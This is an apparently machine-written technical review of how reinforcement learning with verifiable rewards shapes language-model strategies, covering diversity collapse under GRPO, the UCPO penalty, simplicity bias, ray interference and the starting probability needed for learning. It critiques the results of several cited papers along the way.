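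### Why the two accounts differ

The disagreement comes from the choice of gradient. Suppose a policy uses one correct strategy 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and fails in the remaining 10%. In large groups, each correct rollout has an advantage of one third. The plain softmax gradient multiplies this advantage by the strategy's probability, so the logits rise by 0.2 and 0.1 times the learning rate, and the more common strategy pulls ahead. The natural gradient, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume, omits this multiplication, so both logits rise by one third of the learning rate and the ratio of the strategies' probabilities stays at two to one.

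*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives both cases within one framework. Under the plain gradient, the correct strategy with the highest starting probability comes to dominate. The paper's equation for this case has the same form as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equation for STaR, apart from a factor that sets the speed. Under the natural gradient, the proportions among correct strategies don't change.

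Rad and colleagues also find the reverse among wrong answers. The plain gradient pushes the most common wrong answer down hardest, so the wrong answers become more evenly spread as they disappear. Sampling adds random fluctuations to both processes. These shrink with the square root of the group size, so going from 8 rollouts to 32 halves them.

These results about correct strategies are theoretical. The paper's experiments, on a 3-billion-parameter model that writes Python, test how errors in the checker affect success. They do not track which correct solutions survive.

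### Slower, but tied to success

The growth formula contains A⁺, which shrinks as the model improves. In large groups, it falls from 1 at a success rate of 50% to one tenth at 99%. Small groups slow growth further, because at 99% success, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure and so produce no update. The collapse should therefore slow considerably on problems the model has nearly mastered.

However, the same factor slows the remaining improvement. We can work out the combined effect for two correct strategies and a very large number of wrong answers, each so rare that its logit barely moves. The two correct logits θ₁ and θ₂ rise at rates proportional to e^θ₁ and e^θ₂. The advantage multiplies both rates equally, so it changes how fast the logits move but not the path they follow. Along that path, e^(−θ₂) − e^(−θ₁) stays constant. If R is the ratio of the more common strategy's probability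 to the rarer one's, then R − 1/R grows in proportion to the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate).

| Success rate | Leader's share, starting from 60% | Leader's share, starting from 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60% | 51% |
| 90% | 88% | 59% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

In this idealised case, dividing by the standard deviation changes how long the collapse takes but not how much variety the policy has lost by the time it reaches a given success rate. Stopping at 90% success preserves much more variety than continuing to 99%, especially if the strategies started with nearly equal probabilities.

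Lochab and colleagues are partly right to call the loss irreversible once a strategy is too rare to sample. If the rare strategy is better than the dominant one, its higher reward means the plain softmax gradient eventually brings it back, as the previous section explained. If the two are equally good, nothing restores the rare one on average, but it is still in the policy. In the example that starts at 60%, the rarer strategy supplies 1.2% of the correct answers when success reaches 99%, and 64 samples would include it about half the time. Lochab and colleagues estimate that the wait for a rare strategy's next sample is long but finite. If the strategy is then sampled in a group that also contains a failure, it gets the same credit per rollout as the dominant one.

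Near-ties can do more harm than exact ties. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a bandit in which one arm is best, another is almost as good, and many others are much worse. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of the top two arms, in effect chosen at random, has nearly all the probability by the time policy gradient has eliminated the bad arms. If it is the slightly worse one, recovery is slow. The learning rate that avoids this shrinks with the square of the difference in reward between the top two arms, so a difference ten times smaller requires a rate a hundred times smaller.

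### What changes in a language model

A language model follows neither gradient exactly, because its answers share parameters. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measure the resulting interaction between two answers as the inner product of their log-probability gradients, ∇ log π(y₁|x) · ∇ log π(y₂|x). Reinforcing one answer makes the other more probable if this product is positive and less probable if it is negative.

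They applied this measure to a 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and used another language model to sort the solutions by method. Solutions with the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions with different methods, where the effect was weak or negative. This supports treating a method as a single competing strategy, as the bandit models do. The result doesn't establish whether a method's advantage grows with its probability, which is what the two accounts disagree about.

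Sharing between problems must matter in practice, because a run may return to each problem only a few times. When Lochab and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they used each problem twice, with eight rollouts each time. A feedback loop has little chance to develop within one problem over sixteen rollouts, so if such a loop narrows the model's methods, it must carry a preference from one problem to the next. Sharing could also keep a rarer method in use, since a problem that only that method solves would strengthen it on other problems.

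Huang, Xu and Li go further and argue that the loss of strategies eventually destroys accuracy. In two model families and under five training recipes, they saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training, and different methods had become harder to elicit by prompting. They explain this with two theorems, that training concentrates nearly all probability on one strategy and that good accuracy across a varied test set requires several. The drops are a serious problem, but the proposed cause is less certain. In Lochab and colleagues' toy experiment, success remained high while variety disappeared. Losing methods can lower accuracy if different problems need different methods, but another kind of training failure could also reduce accuracy and variety at the same time.

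### A penalty for uneven splits

To make the objective prefer variety, Lochab and colleagues propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). Let Z be the total probability of correct answers, q the policy's distribution among them, and u the uniform distribution over them. For each prompt, the objective is

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

The first term rewards correctness, and the second penalises an uneven split. τ sets the strength of the penalty. For any τ above zero, the best policy gives only correct answers and gives each equally often.

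With u first in the divergence, the gradient weights each correct answer by (1 − τ)q + τu. Reversing the order of u and q would amount to maximising the entropy of the correct answers. The gradient would then weight each answer by its current probability, so rare answers would again have little influence.

UCPO redistributes the credit that GRPO gives to the correct rollouts in a group, keeping the total unchanged but giving more to the less probable ones. Suppose a group contains three correct rollouts, and two of them are each four times as probable as the third. With τ = 0.2, the two common ones receive 0.9 times their usual advantage and the rare one receives 1.2 times. A correct answer missing from the group still receives no credit. UCPO also cannot correct an uneven split between strategies on a problem that the model always solves, because there is no credit to redistribute.

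Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives the average scores in percent and the best pass@64 among five other methods for preserving variety.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 | 77.86 |
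| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 | 83.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 | 72.40 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO, though pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model. UCPO's lead over the best alternative was less than one point in every case. For the distilled 7B model, the largest gain over GRPO was ten points on the AIME 2024 competition, which amounts to three problems out of thirty.

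A more direct measure of variety is the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that do not appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. Across the benchmarks, this share averaged 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO. A higher share can result from using different methods or from writing out the same method differently.

### Is an equal spread a sensible goal?

Lochab and colleagues give two arguments for an equal spread. One is that it protects against changes after training that make some of the correct answers stop working. If one of three equally used strategies fails, the policy keeps two thirds of its success. A 4:2:1 split keeps 43% if the most common strategy fails, and a policy with only one strategy may keep nothing. An equal split is the best protection when we know nothing about which strategy will fail, but an uneven split makes more sense if we know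 that one is more reliable on new problems or needs much less compute. Repeated sampling doesn't require an equal split either, since 64 samples have a 96% chance of including a strategy with a probability of 5%.

They also argue that an equal spread maximises expected reward plus a small entropy bonus, and they state that this optimum contains no wrong answers. That is not quite correct. The optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is now the size of the bonus, so correct answers are equally likely but every wrong answer keeps some probability. With τ = 0.1, each wrong answer is about 22,000 times less likely than each correct one, but if wrong answers outnumber correct ones by a million to one, the policy still fails about 98% of the time. The same problem appeared in the toy experiment, where a stronger entropy bonus put more probability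 on wrong outputs. UCPO avoids it because its penalty applies only among correct answers.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one answer. The theory can treat each strategy as a single item, but the UCPO formula uses the probability of each complete text. If one method can be written in a thousand ways and another in ten, a model that spreads probability equally over those texts uses the first method a hundred times as often. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar raise a similar concern about DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In their analysis, DPO evens out the probabilities of correct answers, which shifts the model towards longer texts.

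They propose to add a "diversity energy" to the objective instead:

D = αH − βQ, with Q = Σ k(y, y′) π(y) π(y′)

Here H is the entropy of the policy, k(y, y′) measures how similar two answers are, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. α and β weight the two parts. Subtracting Q penalizes a policy for concentrating on similar answers. Suppose two correct answers are rewordings of each other, with similarity 1, and a third uses a different method, with similarity 0 to both. Maximizing entropy alone would give each answer a probability of one third, while minimizing Q alone would give each method a probability of one half.

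Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply the similarity penalty only to pairs of correct answers, so that training doesn't reward variety among wrong ones. They prove that training under the natural gradient converges to a single policy that balances reward and variety, provided the combined objective is strictly concave. The penalty must stay small compared with the reward for correctness, or training will favor wrong answers again. The entropy term's weight must also be small, because the term still gives some probability to wrong answers.

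The proposal depends on a similarity measure that compares solutions by method rather than wording. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest comparing numerical representations of the full solutions or, in mathematics, the structure of the proof steps. If the measure responds mainly to wording, the model can avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same method.

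## Easy parts of a task are learned first

In the toy problems so far, strategies differed in their rewards and starting probabilities. Real strategies also differ in how hard they are to learn. Because of simplicity bias, a simple strategy might take over early even if the base model did not favor it. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from supervised learning, where the learner is shown the correct answer to every example.

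### What networks learn early

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the easy parts of a task are learned first. Classifiers first learn how the average input differs between classes, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later more complex statistics. Very early in pretraining, a language model's predictions reflect how common each token is, and soon afterwards how common pairs of tokens are, then triples.

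In these findings, "simple" describes the statistics of the data. Other researchers study the function that the network computes, and find that networks learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that fluctuate rapidly. These two measures of simplicity can disagree. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that occur often in the training data, and that these patterns happen to be simple by both measures.

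Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a third measure. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels in a dataset. The description has to specify a model and then correct the model's errors. For N examples, leaving out a term that is the same for every model, its expected length is

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to specify model p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a crude model takes 100 bits to specify and wastes half a bit per example, while an accurate one takes 1,000 bits and wastes nothing. The crude model gives the shorter description up to 1,800 examples, and the accurate one wins from then on.

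To test this, they trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the color of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue, and networks switched from color to shape as the dataset grew. In another, a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image was a very good clue, but using it meant memorizing many patterns, and networks switched from shape to the edge pattern as the dataset grew. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

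L(p) adds up the extra prediction error before learning levels off, so it measures how quickly a network learns the model. Simple features are therefore learned quickly by definition, and the real test of the theory is whether it predicts the switch. The theory also compares networks trained from scratch on datasets of different sizes, rather than following one network through training. Marty and colleagues note that pretraining lowers L(p) for structure that the network has already learned. A strategy that the base model already uses therefore counts as simple by this measure.

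### A simple rule first, exceptions later

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. There were eight kinds of bug, which differed in three features with two values each. A simple rule based on one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the two exceptions. People learned by trial and error over five blocks of 48 trials and then took a test without feedback. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of trials.

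When the mix of examples stayed constant, people tended to find the simple rule first. In the first block, they classified the exceptions correctly only 44% of the time, worse than guessing, as one would expect if they were applying the simple rule. In the third block, 48% followed only the simple rule and 25% followed the full rule with its exceptions. Using the simple rule may also have helped people find the full one. People using the simple rule moved to the full rule in the next block 30% of the time, compared with 12% for people using neither, although those who found the simple rule may just have been better learners.

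Other groups saw the same examples in a different order, with the exceptions either becoming more common over time or gradually disappearing.

| Order of examples | People using the full rule at test | Networks using the full rule at test |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% |
| Constant mix | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions disappear | 19% | 29% |

These differences could reflect what learners had seen last. To check, Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra final block that had the same mix for every group. After this block, the networks that had seen more and more exceptions still had an advantage of four percentage points on the exceptions. The networks whose exceptions had disappeared caught up completely with the constant-mix group. The researchers did not repeat this check with people.

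Earlier experience also mattered. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned a different task that required either one feature or a combination of two. With a constant mix of examples, 42% of the one-feature group were using the full rule in the last block, compared with 51% of the two-feature group. When exceptions became more common over time, the figures were 79% and 73%. Practice with a simple task seems to make a simple rule harder to abandon, but a suitable order of examples can more than compensate. In the networks, one-feature practice had compressed the internal representation of the bugs into almost a single dimension. When the researchers froze this representation so that practice couldn't change it, the benefit from the order of examples no longer depended on the kind of practice.

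These learners had only two categories to choose from, so finding out that an answer was wrong also revealed the right one, and they could learn from every exception. A language model in reinforcement learning lacks this advantage, because when it gets a problem wrong, it learns only that its answer failed.

### Ray interference

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how an agent that learns only from its own successes can master skills one at a time, with long periods of little progress in between.

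Their smallest example has two contexts and two actions. In language model terms, suppose that algebra problems require code and geometry problems require words. Let J₁ be the probability of choosing code on an algebra problem and J₂ the probability of choosing words on a geometry problem. The policy has three parameters:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The parameter θ₁ affects only algebra, θ₂ affects only geometry, and θ₃ is a general preference for code over words. Raising θ₃ helps with algebra and hurts with geometry.

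Training raises J₁ + J₂. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). The exact REINFORCE gradient then changes θ₁ at rate a, θ₂ at rate b and θ₃ at rate a − b. By the chain rule, the two success rates change at

dJ₁/dt = a(2a − b) and dJ₂/dt = b(2b − a)

If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, then a = 0.09 and b = 0.25. The weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves:

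| Type of training | Change in the skill at 10% | Change in the skill at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −0.0063 | +0.1025 |
| REINFORCE without the shared parameter | +0.0081 | +0.0625 |
| Supervised learning with the shared parameter | +0.117 | +0.025 |

The weaker skill declines whenever b is more than twice a. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises this threshold to four times a. At 10% and 50%, b is 2.8 times a, so the weaker skill would improve under GRPO. At 1% and 10%, b is nine times a, and the weaker skill declines under both methods.

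The decline can be mild. When the two skills start at 10% and 50%, the weaker one falls to about 8% and then recovers. The equations give a much worse result when the skills start at 1% and 10%. The stronger skill reaches 90% after about 14 units of time, where one unit is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Meanwhile, the weaker skill falls to a low of about 0.009%, and it takes about 13,000 units to reach 50%.

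During this long wait, called the plateau, the policy is close to a point where it has mastered one skill and lacks the other. At that point, the first skill cannot improve and the second produces no successes to learn from, so near it both gradients are almost zero. The point is a saddle rather than a peak, and the policy eventually moves away from it.

Supervised learning has no such plateau on the same problem, even though the two skills still compete for θ₃. The factor J(1 − J) becomes 1 − J, as in the earlier comparison of the two objectives, so the weaker skill gets the larger push. When the skills start at 1% and 10% success, the weaker one reaches 50% after about five units of time. Schaul and colleagues prove that total success under supervised learning rises at an ever-slower rate, so progress can't stall and then pick up again.

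The problem arises only when skills compete for shared parameters and learning depends on current success. In the researchers' simulations, it disappeared when they gave each skill its own parameters or had the learner choose actions at random during training. With eight competing skills, the learner typically acquired about three and then added the rest one by one, each after a longer wait than the last.

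### When easy problems help and when they hurt

Sharing can also help. If θ₃ raised both success rates instead of raising one and lowering the other, the minus signs in the equations would become plus signs, and the skill at 10% would improve by 0.0387, almost five times as much as without sharing. So whether easy problems delay hard ones depends on what they have in common.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a language model with 4 billion parameters on one hard problem together with one easy problem. The easy problem was either closely related to the hard one or unrelated, and the model's initial success rate was similar on the two easy problems. With the unrelated problem, the model took much longer to solve the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. The related problem interfered less, though the researchers describe it in one place as slightly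 speeding up learning and in another as slowing it down. Training on 256 easy and 256 hard problems together brought faster early progress on the hard set than training on the hard set alone, but that progress levelled off at a lower level.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that learning some problems can hinder others and that RLVR concentrates on problems the model already solves often. Training on hard problems can also interfere with easier ones, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on either easy or hard mathematics problems. After 512 steps on easy problems, pass@128 was 1.8 to 4.7 points below the base model's on three benchmarks. After 512 steps on hard problems, it was slightly above the base model's on two benchmarks and slightly below on the third. When they extended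 the hard training to 2,048 steps, the model solved more problems that the base model had never solved, but it forgot easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a case where learning easy problems helps with harder ones. In their theory, a small transformer must carry out a chain of operations in order and is rewarded only for the correct final result. Long chains are almost impossible to learn from a random start, but the attention pattern that solves short chains also helps with longer ones. Learning moves smoothly from one level of difficulty to the next if the chains at each level are only a constant factor longer than those at the last. If the gap is large, progress stops for a long time and then jumps, as in grokking. They saw the same contrast when they trained models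 to multiply numbers with different mixes of lengths. Since a gap in difficulty can cause a plateau without any conflict between skills, a plateau alone is not enough to diagnose ray interference.

### The path of least resistance

These studies compare easy and hard problems. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared easy and hard formats for answering the same problem. They conclude that policy optimization inherently favors the simplest behavior that earns a reward.

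In their main experiment, a strict reward required the model to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. A flexible reward also accepted answers with no reasoning block, or with several alternating reasoning and answer blocks. A separate reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using variants of GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE. They report that the model ended up omitting the reasoning block in every run with the flexible reward.

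In 24 comparisons across six models and four tasks, the strict format led by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The flexible reward did better in three of them, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. One of the three was on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, although the researchers claim that the strict format did better there for all models.

This looks like lock-in. The flexible reward also accepts the strict format, and it gives +3 for a correct final answer and −5 for a wrong one. A model that reasoned first and was 3.6 percentage points more accurate would therefore have received about 0.3 more reward per answer. However, the two groups had different prompts. The strict prompt instructed the model to reason first, while the flexible one let it choose to think if it was not comfortable answering. Sanyal and colleagues regard the flexible prompt as neutral, but it presents reasoning as a fallback,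 which may have made direct answers more likely from the start.

A model can drop the reasoning block and still reason. In two printed examples, a model trained with the flexible reward works through the problem inside the answer tags. It gets both problems wrong, while the model trained with the strict reward gets both right. But the answers became shorter in the runs where the researchers plotted length, so some reasoning may have disappeared along with the reasoning block.

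### Three formats and their rewards

In further experiments, the models could earn rewards for three formats. The easy format required only a box around the final answer. The medium format also required answer tags, and the hard format added a reasoning block before the tags. At first the three rewards were equal and added up, so a model that answered in the hard format earned all three.

In this experiment, the researchers report that the easy reward levelled off within 200 to 300 steps, the medium reward rose next, and the hard reward rose last. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which states that the models never learned the hard format. That claim fits a different experiment, in which each answer could earn only one of three equal rewards. There, every run settled on the easy format, and the reward curves for the other two stayed flat.

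Part of the order in the first experiment was inevitable. Every answer in the hard format also satisfied the medium and easy formats, so the easy reward could never lag behind the others. The delay between the rewards is more informative, because all three curves would have risen together if the models had discovered the hard format straight away.

Raising the rewards for the harder formats changed the order in which models learned them. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for the easy, medium and hard formats, and a penalty of 4 for each format missed, a hard-format answer earned 7 in total, a medium one −1 and an easy one −7. The models still learned the easy format first and made little progress on the others for 150 to 200 steps, but then the medium and hard rewards rose almost together. Because the models did eventually learn the hard format, this result doesn't support the abstract's claim that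 models fall back on the simple format even when the complex one earns four times as much.

The experiment with exclusive rewards shows little about whether models give up reward for simplicity, because all three formats earned the same reward. The flat curves suggest that the models hardly ever produced the medium and hard formats. The format check was also very strict because, as printed, it allowed no space or line break between the reasoning and answer blocks. The GRPO and DAPO runs used five rollouts per prompt, so a format the model produced 1% of the time would appear in only about 5% of groups. The models learned a nearly identical hard format when the easier formats earned rewards along the way, which suggests that the main obstacle was finding the hard format rather than following it.

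### What the KL penalty shows

Sanyal and colleagues argue that the policy had to move far from the base model to find the shortcut, so the shortcut is not just a drift towards what the base model already does. Under the flexible reward, the policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 moved further from the base model, earned more reward and gave shorter answers than the one trained with β = 0.3. In a separate run, little happened for about 600 steps, and then the KL divergence and the reward rose sharply and the answers became much shorter.

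The simplest alternative explanation is that the direct format was already common enough to take over immediately. The late change is evidence against this. The rise in KL divergence is weaker evidence, because it would happen even if the format was already common. If a format starts with probability q, using it every time produces a divergence of at least log(1/q). A larger rise could mean the format was rare, but it could also come from changes in wording or length.

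The comparison also doesn't show that the stronger penalty outweighed the shortcut's reward. In the standard objective, the penalty for moving all probability to a format that started at 1% is 0.3 × log(100), or about 1.4, while an answer in an accepted format earned 7 points more than one in a rejected format. The stronger penalty may therefore have only slowed the change, and the two runs lasted only about 250 steps.

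### Simple or just likely?

Sanyal and colleagues call a format easy when it has fewer requirements. But such a format is also easier to produce by accident, and the paper doesn't report how often each model used each format before training. The results could therefore arise because simple strategies are easier to reinforce or because the models sampled them more often at the start.

Some other experiments separate these explanations better. The small networks in the bug study started with almost no preference for either answer, so starting probability can't explain why they learned the simple rule first. But the simple rule also covered three quarters of the examples, so, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, the networks could have learned it first because it was common rather than because it was simple.

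Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, making some digits much more common than others without deliberately varying complexity, and then trained it with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. A digit could therefore be hard because it was rare in pretraining, even if its shape was no more complex. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, however, two easy problems with similar starting success rates had very different effects on the same hard problem, so starting probabilities don't explain everything either.

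To separate simplicity from starting probability in a language model, an experiment would have to vary both. Researchers could choose a simple format and a complex one with the same success rate, and fine-tune copies of one base model to use them in different proportions. They would then run reinforcement learning on each copy with many random seeds. The two explanations predict different outcomes:

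| Starting probability (simple, complex) | If only starting probability matters | If simplicity also matters |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5% | The simple format usually wins | The simple format wins even more reliably |
| 20%, 20% | Each format wins about half the runs | The simple format wins most runs |
| 5%, 50% | The complex format usually wins | The simple format wins more often than its starting share predicts |

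The middle row is the most direct test, and the last row shows how large a head start simplicity can overcome. The formats should also have similar lengths, because some versions of GRPO treat long and short answers differently. Researchers have already set starting probabilities directly in experiments, but a full test would also need to vary simplicity independently.

That is difficult because fine-tuning a model to use a complex format more often also makes the format more familiar, and therefore simpler by Marty and colleagues' measure. The experiment therefore needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of separate requirements in a format. It could also compare how many supervised examples each fine-tuned copy needs to learn to use either format every time. If reinforcement learning settled on the simple format more often from equal starting probabilities,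 even though both formats took the same number of examples to learn, the cause would have to be how reinforcement learning treats the two formats.

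## How likely a strategy must be at the start

Before reinforcement learning, Clay and colleagues fine-tuned copies of several language models to make one particular answer more or less likely. The models came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

### Raising and lowering the probability of one answer

In the first task, the model had to produce a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". One copy of each model was trained on film quotations, a fifth of which were this one, and another copy was trained to avoid it. An answer containing the whole quotation earned a reward of 1, minus at most one half for extra text, and any other answer earned 0. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 10,000 samples.

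| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that started at about 8% or more learned the quotation, while those that started at zero all stayed there. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest model, did not learn it.

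The cases in between are less clear. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, made little progress for about 40 steps and then quickly reached nearly 100%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5%, and the quotation became about twenty times as common, reaching about 10%. The paper describes this run as failing entirely, but the average reward at that rate is at most 0.1, which looks almost flat on a plot from 0 to 1. By the end, Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation more often than Qwen2-7B had at the start, so a longer run might well have succeeded.

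The second task, from the American mathematics competition AIME 2025, was to count the pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training with a 0/1 reward and 10.2% after. A copy first fine-tuned on the correct answer rose from 26.6% to 85.9% with the same training.

A model that started at 3.9% stalled on this AIME problem, while one that started at 3.5% learned the quotation. Measurement error may explain part of the difference. The 3.9% comes from five successes in 128 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The tasks also differ. Successful answers to the quotation task all contain the same text, so reinforcing one directly reinforces the others. Correct solutions to the AIME problem can look quite different, and reinforcing one may do little for the rest.

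### Why there is no fixed threshold

Clay and colleagues report a group size of eight, but only for a different experiment. If they also used groups of eight here, the group-sampling formula gives a 25% chance of at least one success per group at a starting probability of 3.5%, and a 4% chance at 0.5%.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses the wait for a first success in a model with one correct and one wrong answer. Nothing changes until a group contains both, so the policy keeps its starting probability and the number of groups it needs follows a geometric distribution. The average wait is one divided by the chance per group:

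| Starting probability | Average wait, groups of 8 | Average wait, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4 groups | 1.1 groups |
| 0.5% | 25 groups | 3.6 groups |
| 0.01% | 1,250 groups | 157 groups |

A model that succeeds in 0.5% of rollouts needs about as many training steps to reach its first success with groups of 64 as a model that succeeds in 3.5% needs with groups of eight. Larger groups reduce the number of training steps needed, but not the number of rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the first success takes about 10,000 rollouts with either group size.

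Qwen2-7B was probably already learning during its 40-step plateau, but slowly, because successes were still rare. The table suggests that its first success should have appeared after about four groups, so a complete lack of successes probably doesn't explain the plateau.

A failed run therefore shows only that the starting probability was too low for that group size and training length. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified language model in which each prompt has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, the number of rewards a policy gradient method must collect grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. Lowering α from 3.5% to 0.5% means collecting about seven times as many rewards, but learning doesn't suddenly become impossible at any point.

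A run with many prompts returns to each one less often, so the model has fewer chances to find a rare success on each. But what it learns from one prompt can make success on another more likely. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a model had failed in all eight initial attempts. During training, the share solved at least once rose to about 65%. Some of these successes would have come from further sampling without any learning, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. But further sampling alone can't explain the average success rate on these problems, which reached about 49%.

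Groups of rollouts with no correct answer are common on hard problems. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) trained a small vision-language model on about 21,000 mathematics problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The model answered correctly in 3.6% of rollouts, and at the start of training, 85% to 97% of groups of four rollouts contained no correct answer.

The same project shows that a measured starting probability can be misleading. On the full set of 52,964 problems, the base model scored 3.5% under the training reward, which required answers in a particular format. When the researchers ignored the format, the same answers scored 43.4%. A low score may therefore mean that the model often solves the problem but rarely uses the required format.

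The starting probability a strategy needs also depends on the strategies it competes with. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a problem in which one choice is always rewarded and the opposite choice is rewarded half the time. Training strengthens the better choice if the base model makes it often enough. Otherwise, training can settle on the worse choice, even though the model sometimes samples the better one at first.

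### Partial credit

A reward for partial success lets a model learn before it has ever succeeded completely. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues used a reward of 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the target and n is the length of the longer text. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.7%.

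Partial credit also rewarded near misses almost as much as exact matches. The target has 68 characters and leaves out the apostrophe in "you're". An answer that adds the apostrophe earns 0.986 but counts as a failure in the final test. The runner-up in the coverage collapse example similarly earned almost as much as the best answer. The copy of Qwen3-1.7B that started at 14.0% ended with a lower rate of exact matches under partial credit than under the 0/1 reward, but the copy of Qwen3-8B that started at 42.8% reached 100% under both.

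For the AIME problem, another language model checked each solution for five intermediate steps. Later steps earned larger rewards, and all five together earned 0.6. The correct answer, 117, earned 1, and 118, which results from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. With these rewards, the model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. Some of its new solutions combined steps differently from the solution the researchers had used for fine-tuning.

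The copy trained to avoid the correct answer never solved the problem, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. A policy can earn exactly 0.6 by always answering 118, or by completing all the steps without reaching the right answer. The copy may therefore have settled on a decent strategy, like the one in the toy problem with three strategies.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the two kinds of reward for models that solve puzzles by generating video. A 0/1 reward was enough for mazes, which the starting model often solved, but it gave little signal on two harder puzzles, Sokoban and FlowFree, where success was close to zero.

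### Can reinforcement learning teach something new?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent. Clay and colleagues present their results with partial credit as a counterexample, but the solutions that became common were already in the base model. At a success rate of 3.9%, 128 attempts at the AIME problem would include at least one correct solution 99% of the time. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and did not learn it with partial credit. These experiments show that partial credit can make rare successes common, but not that it can produce solutions the base model lacks.

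Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, provide stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can go further. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the center to the end of a particular branch. The model never found it, and four training methods also failed, including two that give credit for individual steps.

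The step-level credit failed because it depended on complete successes. To judge a step, these methods have a model finish the answer several times from that point and check whether it succeeds more often than it did before the step. When every attempt fails, no step gets credit. The researchers then used stronger models, which solved 65% or 85% of the problems, to finish the answers. At least half of the steps now received credit, but training still failed, and the answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Partial credit therefore has to guide the model towards steps it can build on, as well as vary between answers.

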